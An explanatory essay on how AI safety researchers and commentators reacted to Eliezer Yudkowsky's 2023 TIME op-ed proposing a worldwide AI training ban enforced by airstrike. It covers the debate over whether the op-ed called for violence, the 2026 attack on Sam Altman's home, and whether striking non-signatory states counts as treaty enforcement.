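# How AI safety researchers reacted to Yudkowsky's 2023 call to enforce a training ban by airstrike

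## What the op-ed proposed and who was listening

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky argued that if anyone built an artificial intelligence much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training large AI models. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. His audience included people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, who already took the danger seriously. The field had developed partly around his writing, and its members split over the lines about airstrikes and nuclear war, which he was still defending in 2026.

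### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher and writer. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such a system would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to the problem of making it share them, now called alignment. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked mainly on the underlying mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or the field's work in general, would succeed in time.

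After ChatGPT made extinction from AI a subject of general conversation, MIRI moved much of its effort in 2023 from research to addressing the public. It started an AI governance program only in 2024. Yudkowsky was therefore fairly new to proposing policy when he wrote the op-ed. He had spent two decades working on a technical solution and had stopped expecting one.

### The pause letter

Yudkowsky wrote the op-ed in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the same month. During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Training the largest models takes a big cluster of specialized chips,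 called GPUs, running for weeks or months.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. If the labs did not quickly agree to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. Two days after the op-ed, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute stressed that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute listed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, first among the prominent signatories. Like Yudkowsky, the signatories wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but they did not address what should happen if a country refused to stop.

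Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that he respected the people who had signed and that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that they were "asking for too little". The letter was about AI that can compete with humans, while he was worried about the next stage, when a system is smarter than its makers. He thought a lab could cross the critical line without noticing. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making a superhuman one safe could take at least half as long. He argued that researchers couldn't learn from their failures as engineers usually do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He also saw no plan that would benefit from a six-month delay. OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had in his view no plan at all.

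### The proposal

Instead, he first called for shutting down every large GPU cluster and stopping every large training run, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exemption for governments or militaries. If he could write the laws freely, he might exempt AIs trained solely to solve biology problems, as long as they weren't trained on internet text or to the point of talking or planning. He would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

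Yudkowsky next proposes a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. To keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, states would immediately make multinational agreements and track every GPU sold. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. Last, he proposes using force if a country builds a cluster anyway.

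The op-ed doesn't give a figure for the ceiling, a minimum size for a "large" cluster or an institution to run the scheme. Yudkowsky recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that TIME had given him one day to write it. His colleagues at MIRI supplied the missing parts two and a half years after the op-ed, in the full treaty they drafted for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

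According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. GPT-4 took more than 10^25, so the ban would cover runs a tenth of that size. States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. The draft still allows military action, but only as a last resort after measures such as sanctions.

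### Why training was the target

Training needs equipment that inspectors can find and count. A finished model is a file that its holder can copy and run on far less hardware than the training took, so a ban that applied only to finished models would have to track copies of software. Chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. MIRI argues elsewhere that checking whether a rival is keeping its word gets easier once governments know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

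Better algorithms and chips will eventually let smaller clusters do what only large ones can do now. MIRI concedes this, so its draft also restricts some kinds of research. Those restrictions are much more intrusive than anything on the op-ed's list, and research is harder to monitor than a data center.

The focus on hardware also explains why Yudkowsky cared so much about countries that stay out of a ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that shutting down one company leaves more chips for its competitors, and that if data centers were legal only in Iceland, Iceland could still produce the system that kills everyone. He writes that stopping 5 percent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than reduce the death toll by 5 percent. Anyone who accepts this argument needs a plan for countries that refuse to join. In 2023, other advocates of a halt mostly left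 that problem to diplomats, while Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes.

### The enforcement passage

The enforcement passage contains five claims in two sentences. People on all sides tended to treat them as a single idea, but a person can accept some of the claims without the others.

Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a violation of the moratorium. He was not yet calling for any particular weapon, but he was accepting that people might die to enforce the rule, and that started the argument over the word "violence". He replied that states using force under rules announced in advance differ from anyone who attacks on their own initiative.

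**(b) The rule applies to countries that never joined.** In Yudkowsky's proposal, the trigger is an intelligence report that "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, even if it has not trained anything yet. His defenders described this as an enforceable treaty. Critics answered that a treaty binds only the states that sign it, so bombing a country that did not sign is not treaty enforcement.

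**(c) The means is an airstrike.** Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing a state's conditional readiness to hit one building, but social media users soon reduced this to a slogan about bombing data centers, which he calls a fabricated quotation. The dispute over violence was mostly about this clause. The idea unexpectedly returned in 2025, when other writers began proposing a version that didn't depend on a worldwide ban, in which rival powers would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage or strike data centers.

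**(d) Preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing nuclear war.** Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". This ranking follows almost directly from his forecast, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. To readers who didn't share the forecast, he seemed to be setting a speculative danger above a real one.

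**(e) Some risk of nuclear war is acceptable.** Allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is needed to make large training runs less likely. Two days later, he explained that he meant the risk of the other side retaliating and was not proposing first use of nuclear weapons. Someone may accept the ranking in (d), that extinction is the worse outcome, and still reject this claim, because they think AI is unlikely to cause extinction or that a strike on a nuclear power is more likely to lead to nuclear war than to close a data center.

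Both (d) and (e) therefore led people back to p(doom), the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 percent. Later in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

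People who give different probabilities of "doom" may not disagree, because they mean different things by the word, look ahead over different periods, and may or may not assume that someone builds a very powerful AI. A month after the op-ed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover.

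Some people who could accept every claim in the passage still wished Yudkowsky had kept it out of a mass-market magazine.

### Where people argued

Much of the written record comes from Twitter and two forums. One of the forums, LessWrong, is a community blog that grew out of essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2012 on reasoning, decision theory and AI. Its regular readers know his case in detail, and many accept large parts of it.

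The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them consider AI one of the most serious problems, but others joined out of concern for global health or animal welfare. Skeptics on the forum spoke up early.

On Twitter, Yudkowsky faced libertarians and supporters of fast AI development who had no reason to read him charitably. He posted his clarifications there on 30 and 31 March, and users then copied them to both forums, below the text of the op-ed.

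Comments on these sites are good evidence of which arguments people made, but not of how many researchers believed them. Commenters are self-selected, and pseudonyms often hide whether they work at AI labs or MIRI, or are students or interested outsiders. Vote counts aren't a reliable measure of researchers' agreement either, because readers can upvote a comment they find useful but disagree with, and both forums give more weight to the votes of well-regarded users.

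LessWrong's moderators also asked people who doubted the basic case for AI risk to take their doubts to a separate thread. The discussion under the op-ed therefore leans towards people who accepted the premise and argued about the remedy, and it doesn't show how common their views were in the field. Silence is also hard to interpret, because anyone who worked at an AI company or hoped to advise a government had good reason not to discuss airstrikes under their own name. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that more researchers were willing to predict catastrophe in private than in public.

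## Whether the passage was a call for violence

LessWrong users began arguing almost at once about whether the passage was a call for violence. One commenter quoted the lines about the airstrike, guessed that they would be controversial, and wrote that they were "not in any way a call for violence". They reasoned that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons make war less likely, because every country knows where the limits are and what will happen to anyone who crosses them. Another user replied that it was "absolutely a call for violence".

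The two agreed that Yudkowsky had proposed that states be ready to destroy a data center in a country that had not joined the agreement, and that people might die as a result. They disagreed about whether it was fair to call this "violence". The word mattered because people who hear that someone has called for violence usually picture a bomber or an assassin.

### The defense

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter by citing George Orwell and the science fiction novelist Robert Heinlein. Orwell had observed that totalitarian governments win support for mass killing by describing it in euphemisms. Heinlein thought that citizens who carry no gun should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry one for them. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who proposes a law should admit the force needed to enforce it, because people who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them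 if they try to escape. He argued that a treaty that works may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He wrote that he had stated the harm his own treaty could do so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great, and that people who shouted "violence" instead were punishing him for his frankness.

Yudkowsky answered his critics that even if every law rests on force, "violence" in ordinary speech usually means unlawful force. Someone who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" isn't objecting to taxes or to hitting back at a mugger. He gave the example of zoning rules, which he thinks are often wrong and which a city also enforces, in the end, with guns. Someone who shot a city councilor over those rules and then said the councilor had been violent first would be misusing the word. Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is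 always wrong, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

Yudkowsky had distinguished violence by individuals from force used by states seven weeks before the op-ed, so he did not invent the distinction to answer criticism of the airstrike passage. In February 2023 he complained of a campaign to portray alignment researchers as advocates of violence, and specified that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. In the same post he said he favored, in principle, police or even military action against laboratories working on superpathogens, and that he would back a treaty banning large training runs.

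Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the passage by arguing that people commonly understand a "call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, for launching a war, or for some other specific and imminent violent act. Yudkowsky had asked governments to be ready to use force if somebody defied a future agreement. Mowshowitz compared this to the police being willing to shoot bank robbers, which is meant to deter robberies. He accepted that a strict pacifist could reject all such force, but said that almost everyone else wants governments to enforce their rules.

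Mowshowitz reported that Alyssa Vance, Richard Ngo and others had defended the distinction on practical grounds. If "violence" covers every proposal for a law, nobody can declare themselves against violence in a way that rules out murder but allows regulation. Stefan Schubert, a researcher associated with effective altruism, illustrated this by imagining one person condemning terrorism against AI labs and another replying that the first must then oppose any ambitious regulation of AI, since it too relies on violence "in the final instance".

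Mowshowitz's definition weakens the defense. He counts a call to launch a war as a call for violence, even if states would do the bombing, and most governments would regard a missile strike on their territory as an act of war. The defense therefore has to rely on the strike being conditional. Yudkowsky had already partly undercut that argument in his reply, where he wrote that threatening force and never having to use it is not very different, morally, from using it, though he thought Orwell would have disagreed and counted the actual deaths.

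### The objection and its test cases

The user who called the passage "absolutely" a call for violence argued that enforcing an agreement means holding people to something they agreed to, but that Yudkowsky's rule would also apply to a country that had agreed to nothing, so stronger states would just be imposing their will on it. The user imagined the coalition telling such a country that it would be bombed if it collected more than ten H100s, and compared that to a robber's "Your money or your life." The objection doesn't depend on the law on non-signatories, since an airstrike kills the people in the building whatever document authorizes it. The user told defenders who thought violence was justified to say so and to stop pretending that airstrikes weren't violence.

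One commenter wrote that people who urged the invasion of Iraq in 2003 were "unambiguously" calling for violence, although they presented the war as self-defense. This comparison is a problem for Yudkowsky's defenders, because launching a war falls under Mowshowitz's own definition. They can reply that the advocates of the invasion wanted a particular war within months, while Yudkowsky was describing what a coalition should do if someone broke a future ban. But the invasion of Iraq was also conditional, at least formally, since President Bush first gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum. Another user wrote that a missile strike on one compound isn't a war, though the country attacked might treat it as one. The op-ed is further from a call for war than the case for invading Iraq was, but the difference is only one of degree.

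The death penalty is a harder case for anyone who relies on lawfulness to argue that the passage was not a call for violence. A user asked whether the objectors would count any proposal to execute people for a crime as a call for violence. The answer was yes. On this view, someone who promotes the death penalty for apostasy from Islam is calling for violence against people who leave the religion, and someone who wants rapists executed is calling for violence against rapists, "whether or not it is justified".

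The apostasy example is convincing. Even if a state publishes such a law, holds trials under it, and leaves everyone free to stay safe by keeping the faith, most people in liberal countries would still say that its supporters were calling for violence. The rape example is less convincing, because a supporter of that law sounds to most people like someone who wants harsh sentences. Yet the two laws have the same form. The difference seems to be whether the listener thinks the state has a right to punish the act at all. If people use "calling for violence" this way, they cannot settle whether Yudkowsky did it until they decide whether building a huge GPU cluster is a crime against everyone else, which was their original disagreement.

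The objectors' last example was a drone strike. If you call for one in Pakistan and it kills someone, the commenter asked, what were you calling for if not violence? Drone strikes resemble the op-ed's airstrike more closely than executions do, because in both a state kills people abroad who have no say in its laws. However, people who live near a drone's target often get no warning, and there may be no rule they could have followed to stay safe. A government that keeps building a data center after a public ultimatum has had a warning and a rule it could have followed, though the technicians working there may have had neither.

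Several people in the thread took intermediate positions. One granted that the passage was technically a conditional call for violence, but said that people reserve that phrase for extreme cases and don't apply it to a treaty against chemical weapons. Another worried that, because simple messages spread faster than complicated ones, the public would take "Eliezer advocated violence" to mean a plan to bomb data centers without the coalition or the treaty. A third accepted the word "violence" but argued that this kind is justified, because a rogue dictator might be building something that would kill far more people than the strike.

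One of the critics, who disliked arguing over definitions, tried to describe Yudkowsky's position without labeling it a call for violence. According to this description, Yudkowsky wants states to coordinate to destroy large GPU clusters, even though this might kill people and risk a nuclear retaliation that kills millions, because he thinks saving mankind is worth even that. The critic thought this sounded like a call for violence but wasn't sure.

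The longer description is better than either slogan. "He called for violence" leaves out that states would act, and only after a warning, while "It was not in any way a call for violence" leaves out that people would die, including some who lived in a country that never accepted the rule. The defenders were right about how most listeners would understand "He called for violence", but the objectors were also right that lawful procedure does not make an airstrike milder.

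### The charge of incitement

Someone can accept that Yudkowsky called only for state force and still worry that a frightened reader might turn violent. Mike Solana, a technology writer, predicted in 2023 that AI safety people would get someone killed. He also argued that they couldn't believe their own forecasts, because if they did, they would be out killing people themselves. Mowshowitz pointed out that these accusations fit together oddly, since Solana treated the forecasters' restraint as proof of insincerity while blaming them in advance for the violence of anyone who believed them.

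Some forum users shared part of the worry. One commenter concluded that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence but was "dancing fairly close to the line". The commenter thought that violence usually fails, but conceded that it might be rational for someone who expected AI to become vastly more capable very suddenly and thought doom highly likely. Another user, on LessWrong, remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to object to individual violence mostly because it was ineffective.

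The discussion was hypothetical until November 2025, when OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI, a protest group with a policy of nonviolence, and had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning that policy. According to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, his former colleagues found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the security staff of the major AI companies. He was still missing in April 2026.

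The first actual attack came on 10 April 2026. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that at about four in the morning, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning.

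Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he traveled from Texas to kill Altman. They say that after leaving the house he tried to break the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say that in the document he argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him.

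The two federal charges, attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, carry up to 20 and 10 years in prison respectively. California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, the second for a security guard at the house. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) gives the possible state sentence as 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty. In July his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). That month, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

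Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack within hours. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Two protest groups also had to explain their contact with the suspect. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt through protests and petitions, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One, from December 2025, said that it was "time to actually act". None contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events.

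Stop AI first said, in a statement published by Common Dreams, that as far as it knew, the attack involved nobody who had ever been associated with it. Within days it added that Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum some months before, introduced himself, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after getting a firm yes. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

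Critics of the movement blamed its rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She said such talk can radicalize young and anxious followers even without an explicit call for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

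Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagreed with Weiss-Blatt. He warned against conflating people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it, and thought that ignoring the second group's concerns could push a few of them to extremes. PauseAI made a similar argument in its own defense, saying that removing the organized, peaceful movement would leave isolated and desperate individuals with nobody urging restraint.

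Little public evidence connects the attack with the enforcement passage. The federal prosecutors' summary contains nothing about Yudkowsky, treaties or data centers, and the document they describe was about killing executives. If Weiss-Blatt is right about the mechanism, the forecast of extinction led to the attack, and her charge applies to everyone who has publicly made that forecast, including people who never mentioned an airstrike. The suspect spent time in places where people discussed that forecast, and according to court documents he feared extinction. But two of the communities he approached had warned him against violence, and his lawyer attributes the attack to psychosis. This single case therefore can't show how much the rhetoric contributed.

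### Why Yudkowsky says only law can work

In 2023 Yudkowsky had relied on the way people use the word "violence". Soon after the attack, he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which offered a reason for that usage. He argues that in a well-run country, the state's force is predictable and avoidable. People know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes, and the force comes from so few sources that even a fairly dim person can learn the rules. He grants that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, and that the laws may be very unjust. But even a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest knows how to stay alive. Yudkowsky therefore thinks people are right to feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence.

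Yudkowsky applies the same test to states. A country can avoid an airstrike only if it knows in advance what would provoke one, so on this view the enforcement passage's blunt wording counts in its favor. The test also explains his position on Altman. He thinks the law should forbid Altman, like everyone else, to build a superintelligence, and that Altman should have nothing to fear beyond the law, "nor fire in the night".

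The other half of the essay is about whether private violence could achieve anything. Yudkowsky had long been asked why people who expect extinction don't resort to violence, and he answers that it would not prevent extinction. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a scientist died before making a crucial discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. He argues that only a rule that applies everywhere could stop the technology, and that no private attacker can impose one.

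He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who starts killing puppies because their child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He also points to the people who feared nuclear war in 1945. They built a coalition and eventually an international regime against proliferation, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were serious.

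This is a good answer to Solana's claim that believers in doom ought to be killers, since believing in a danger gives no one a reason to do something that wouldn't reduce it. It is a weaker answer to Weiss-Blatt, who was talking about how fear affects unstable people, not about what a forecast logically implies. Yudkowsky replies to that charge that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, that they do ask, and that they can't succeed every time given how common mental illness is. If one disturbed person's possible reaction determined what everyone else may say, people could not discuss any sufficiently large danger.

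He accused some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, of goading their opponents into violence. He told young readers to infer that violence would not hurt the people goading them. A commenter pointed out that one of the posts he had reproduced was a joke meant to make the same point.

Others in the field made similar arguments. *You can't trust violence*, by an AI safety advocate who knew of no earlier violent incident in the cause's name, predicted that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. It also predicted that terrorism would lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight much harder, along with the international cooperation that a worldwide ban needs.

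### Replies to the essay

Several commenters thought that Yudkowsky had overstated how useless violence is. An attacker may not expect to stop all AI at once. One commenter suggested that he might hope to frighten executives into slowing down, and another that he might want to draw attention to the cause. A third objected to Yudkowsky's analogy with puppies and cancer, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence on how fast AI develops. A closer comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power plants to prevent cancer. The people Yudkowsky most needed to persuade would not recognize themselves in his analogy.

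This point has some merit, because the claim that removing one person or company achieves nothing depends on Yudkowsky's view that a short delay is worthless. People who hoped a six-month pause would help can't rely on that claim, because by their reasoning a few months might matter. They need the further argument that violence harms the cause more than it helps. One commenter made this argument, saying that local efforts are worth making when they help to build a coalition for global ones, and that political violence makes coalitions harder to build.

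Yudkowsky had said that, statistically, movements with nonviolent doctrines more often reach their goals, especially in countries with functioning police. Commenters asked which statistics he meant. One of them had reviewed the research a few months earlier and was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work, 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire.

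Part of the evidence was a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about peaceful protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.12. The results are evidence for peaceful protest, but they don't show that violence reduces support for a cause.

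Another commenter doubted even that, arguing that a violent movement that wins can intimidate people into not calling it violent, so the record leaves out successes. The commenter added that researchers are reluctant to write a paper called "violent protests work", and that reviewers would not want to approve it. The same commenter noted that former members of the Weather Underground, which carried out bombings in the United States in the 1970s, now hold desirable university posts. Others answered that a member's later career does not show whether the bombings advanced the group's aims.

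The reviewer conceded that the literature is too coarse to compare a purely peaceful movement with one that has a violent fringe. This comparison matters most here, and Yudkowsky's "say the numbers" overstates the evidence on it.

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky argued about results at all, which led some readers to infer that he would approve of terrorism if it worked. He denied this on Twitter and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that human brains are so prone to self-serving error that anyone who concludes they should do a terrible thing for the greater good ought to distrust the conclusion. Other AI safety people simply said that trying to murder Altman was evil. One commenter, unsatisfied by both responses, said the long practical argument makes people nervous because anyone who needs several pages to explain why terrorism is a bad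 idea seems to have stepped outside ordinary morality, and listeners can't tell what such a person might conclude next. Yudkowsky's choice to argue about results is understandable, since a reader who already thinks murder might save the world won't be moved by hearing that it is wrong, but the order of his argument was unfortunate for everyone else.

In the most searching reply, one commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no reason to think that states provide the predictable punishment and private people the vigilantism. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because of its official standing. Modern states also use force capriciously, the commenter added, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The commenter went further than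 most and wrote that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those "who seem to be trying to kill everyone". Another user asked what people should do when the law will not act and got another practical answer, which was that private violence would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries and that passing a law is easier.

A reader in Russia wrote that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force had felt unintuitive, and that they realized why a day later. Russian statutes on fraud and extremism are so broad that nearly everyone breaks them, and the authorities then choose whom to punish. These laws exist to be broken, so people can't avoid force by obeying them. Yudkowsky had limited his account to a "high-functioning ideal state", but his ban has to work in every country, including ones like Russia. The reader thought the ban might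 work there anyway. When the Russian government failed to block tools for evading censorship, it ordered technology companies to cut off customers who used them, and the companies began to comply.

Predictability also doesn't settle whether a threat is legitimate, which was at issue in the 2023 comparison to "Your money or your life". A protection racket can be perfectly predictable. The shopkeeper knows who is coming, how much to pay, and that paying will keep the windows intact. Yudkowsky grants that avoidable force can still be unjust, so he needs another reason why a coalition may set rules for countries outside it. A country that never joined could see the strike coming, know how to avoid it, and still dispute the coalition's right to make the rule.

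## Whether striking a non-signatory is treaty enforcement

A country might dispute the coalition's right to make the rule. Yudkowsky's defenders responded that he was asking for an arms control treaty that members would enforce, and that governments had signed such treaties before. One supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum described the proposal as "international treaties with teeth".

### The treaty defense

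The defense of such strikes begins with the point that members of an agreement nobody will enforce have little reason to trust each other, since any of them could be secretly training a forbidden model. A LessWrong commenter later argued that treaties, like national laws, are real only to the degree that somebody credibly threatens to enforce them.

Yudkowsky added that clear terms make war less likely. He blamed both world wars on countries that had not made plain what would make them fight. He imagined Britain, the United States and China becoming convinced that large training runs could kill everyone, while Russia built a GPU cluster in the belief that its threats would protect it. If the three countries were going to strike anyway, he argued, Russia needed to know that in advance. He thought this held even if they were wrong about AI, because governments act on what they believe. The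 Second World War is a weaker example than he suggests, because a clear warning helps only if the other side believes it. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler still invaded that September.

Defenders also expected force to come last. One argued that if the major countries ever signed such a treaty, smaller ones would probably close a rogue data center when asked. If they refused, diplomacy would come next, then probably economic sanctions, and only then an airstrike. This is a reasonable guess about how governments would behave, but Yudkowsky included none of these intermediate steps in the op-ed, where he went from an intelligence report to an airstrike in one sentence.

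Another supporter thought the proposal was not unusual for anyone who believes advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In this supporter's view, Yudkowsky had only been franker than most people about what treating AI development like nuclear proliferation would mean.

### Whom a treaty binds

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong pointed to Yudkowsky's words "a country outside the agreement". One on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he wanted to attack any country building AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed, and that this "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". The critic also disliked the phrase "with teeth", because readers might not realize that it meant bombing. A critic on LessWrong noted that Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons, and faced no military action for it.

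The critics are right about the law of treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, which codifies that law, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Members of a coalition can promise each other to strike outsiders, and a strike would fulfill that promise, but the country they hit would not have violated the treaty.

Within days, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He wanted one anyway because a plan that needs every country to sign voluntarily fails as soon as one refuses. "There's extraordinary, and then there's impossible," he wrote. He did not expect any coalition to adopt his plan.

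Some of Yudkowsky's defenders claimed more for the proposal than he did by presenting it as ordinary arms control. He presented it as a last resort that the danger would justify. A coalition striking a country that never signed the treaty can't appeal to that country's consent, so it has to show that the danger is real.

### What the precedents support

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was the most common comparison. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to build any. In return, the five members that already had them promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to pursue disarmament. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but even in 2025 there were only nine. A LessWrong writer who is skeptical of AI treaties gave much of the credit for the low number to military, political and economic pressure from the great powers, above all the United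 States.

That record supports the claim that arms control needs force behind it, but not a written commitment to bomb countries that don't join the treaty. One critic noted that many experts had expected nuclear weapons to spread much further, and that governments had limited their spread with "a lighter hand" than a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

Yudkowsky's side replies that milder enforcement isn't enough for AI. The world has survived the nuclear treaty's failures, but he expects nobody to survive the first superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea in a note as countries that got nuclear weapons despite the treaty. It argues that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would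 be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If so, that is a reason to go further than the nuclear treaty does, but the nuclear treaty can't then serve as a precedent for doing so.

A defender of the op-ed asked whether a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly flouted it wouldn't face retaliation, possibly including military force. The defender guessed that the convention's supporters had imagined something like that, but gave no example. Under the convention, members can complain to the UN Security Council. The most notorious violator was a member, the Soviet Union, whose secret program employed tens of thousands of people and ran from 1975 until the early 1990s. No state used force to stop it. This is weak evidence about what states would tolerate, though, because the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower and Western intelligence failed to detect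 the program for most of that time.

Israel's airstrikes on reactors look more like what Yudkowsky described. Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, in 1981 and a suspected secret reactor in Syria in 2007. A forum commenter noted that neither attack led to war. Yudkowsky himself cited Osirak and argued that, without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

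Another commenter answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the rogue data center belonged to a nuclear power. They are also poor examples of enforcing a treaty against a non-signatory, because Iraq and Syria had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not. Israel acted on its own judgment of its security, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid on Iraq.

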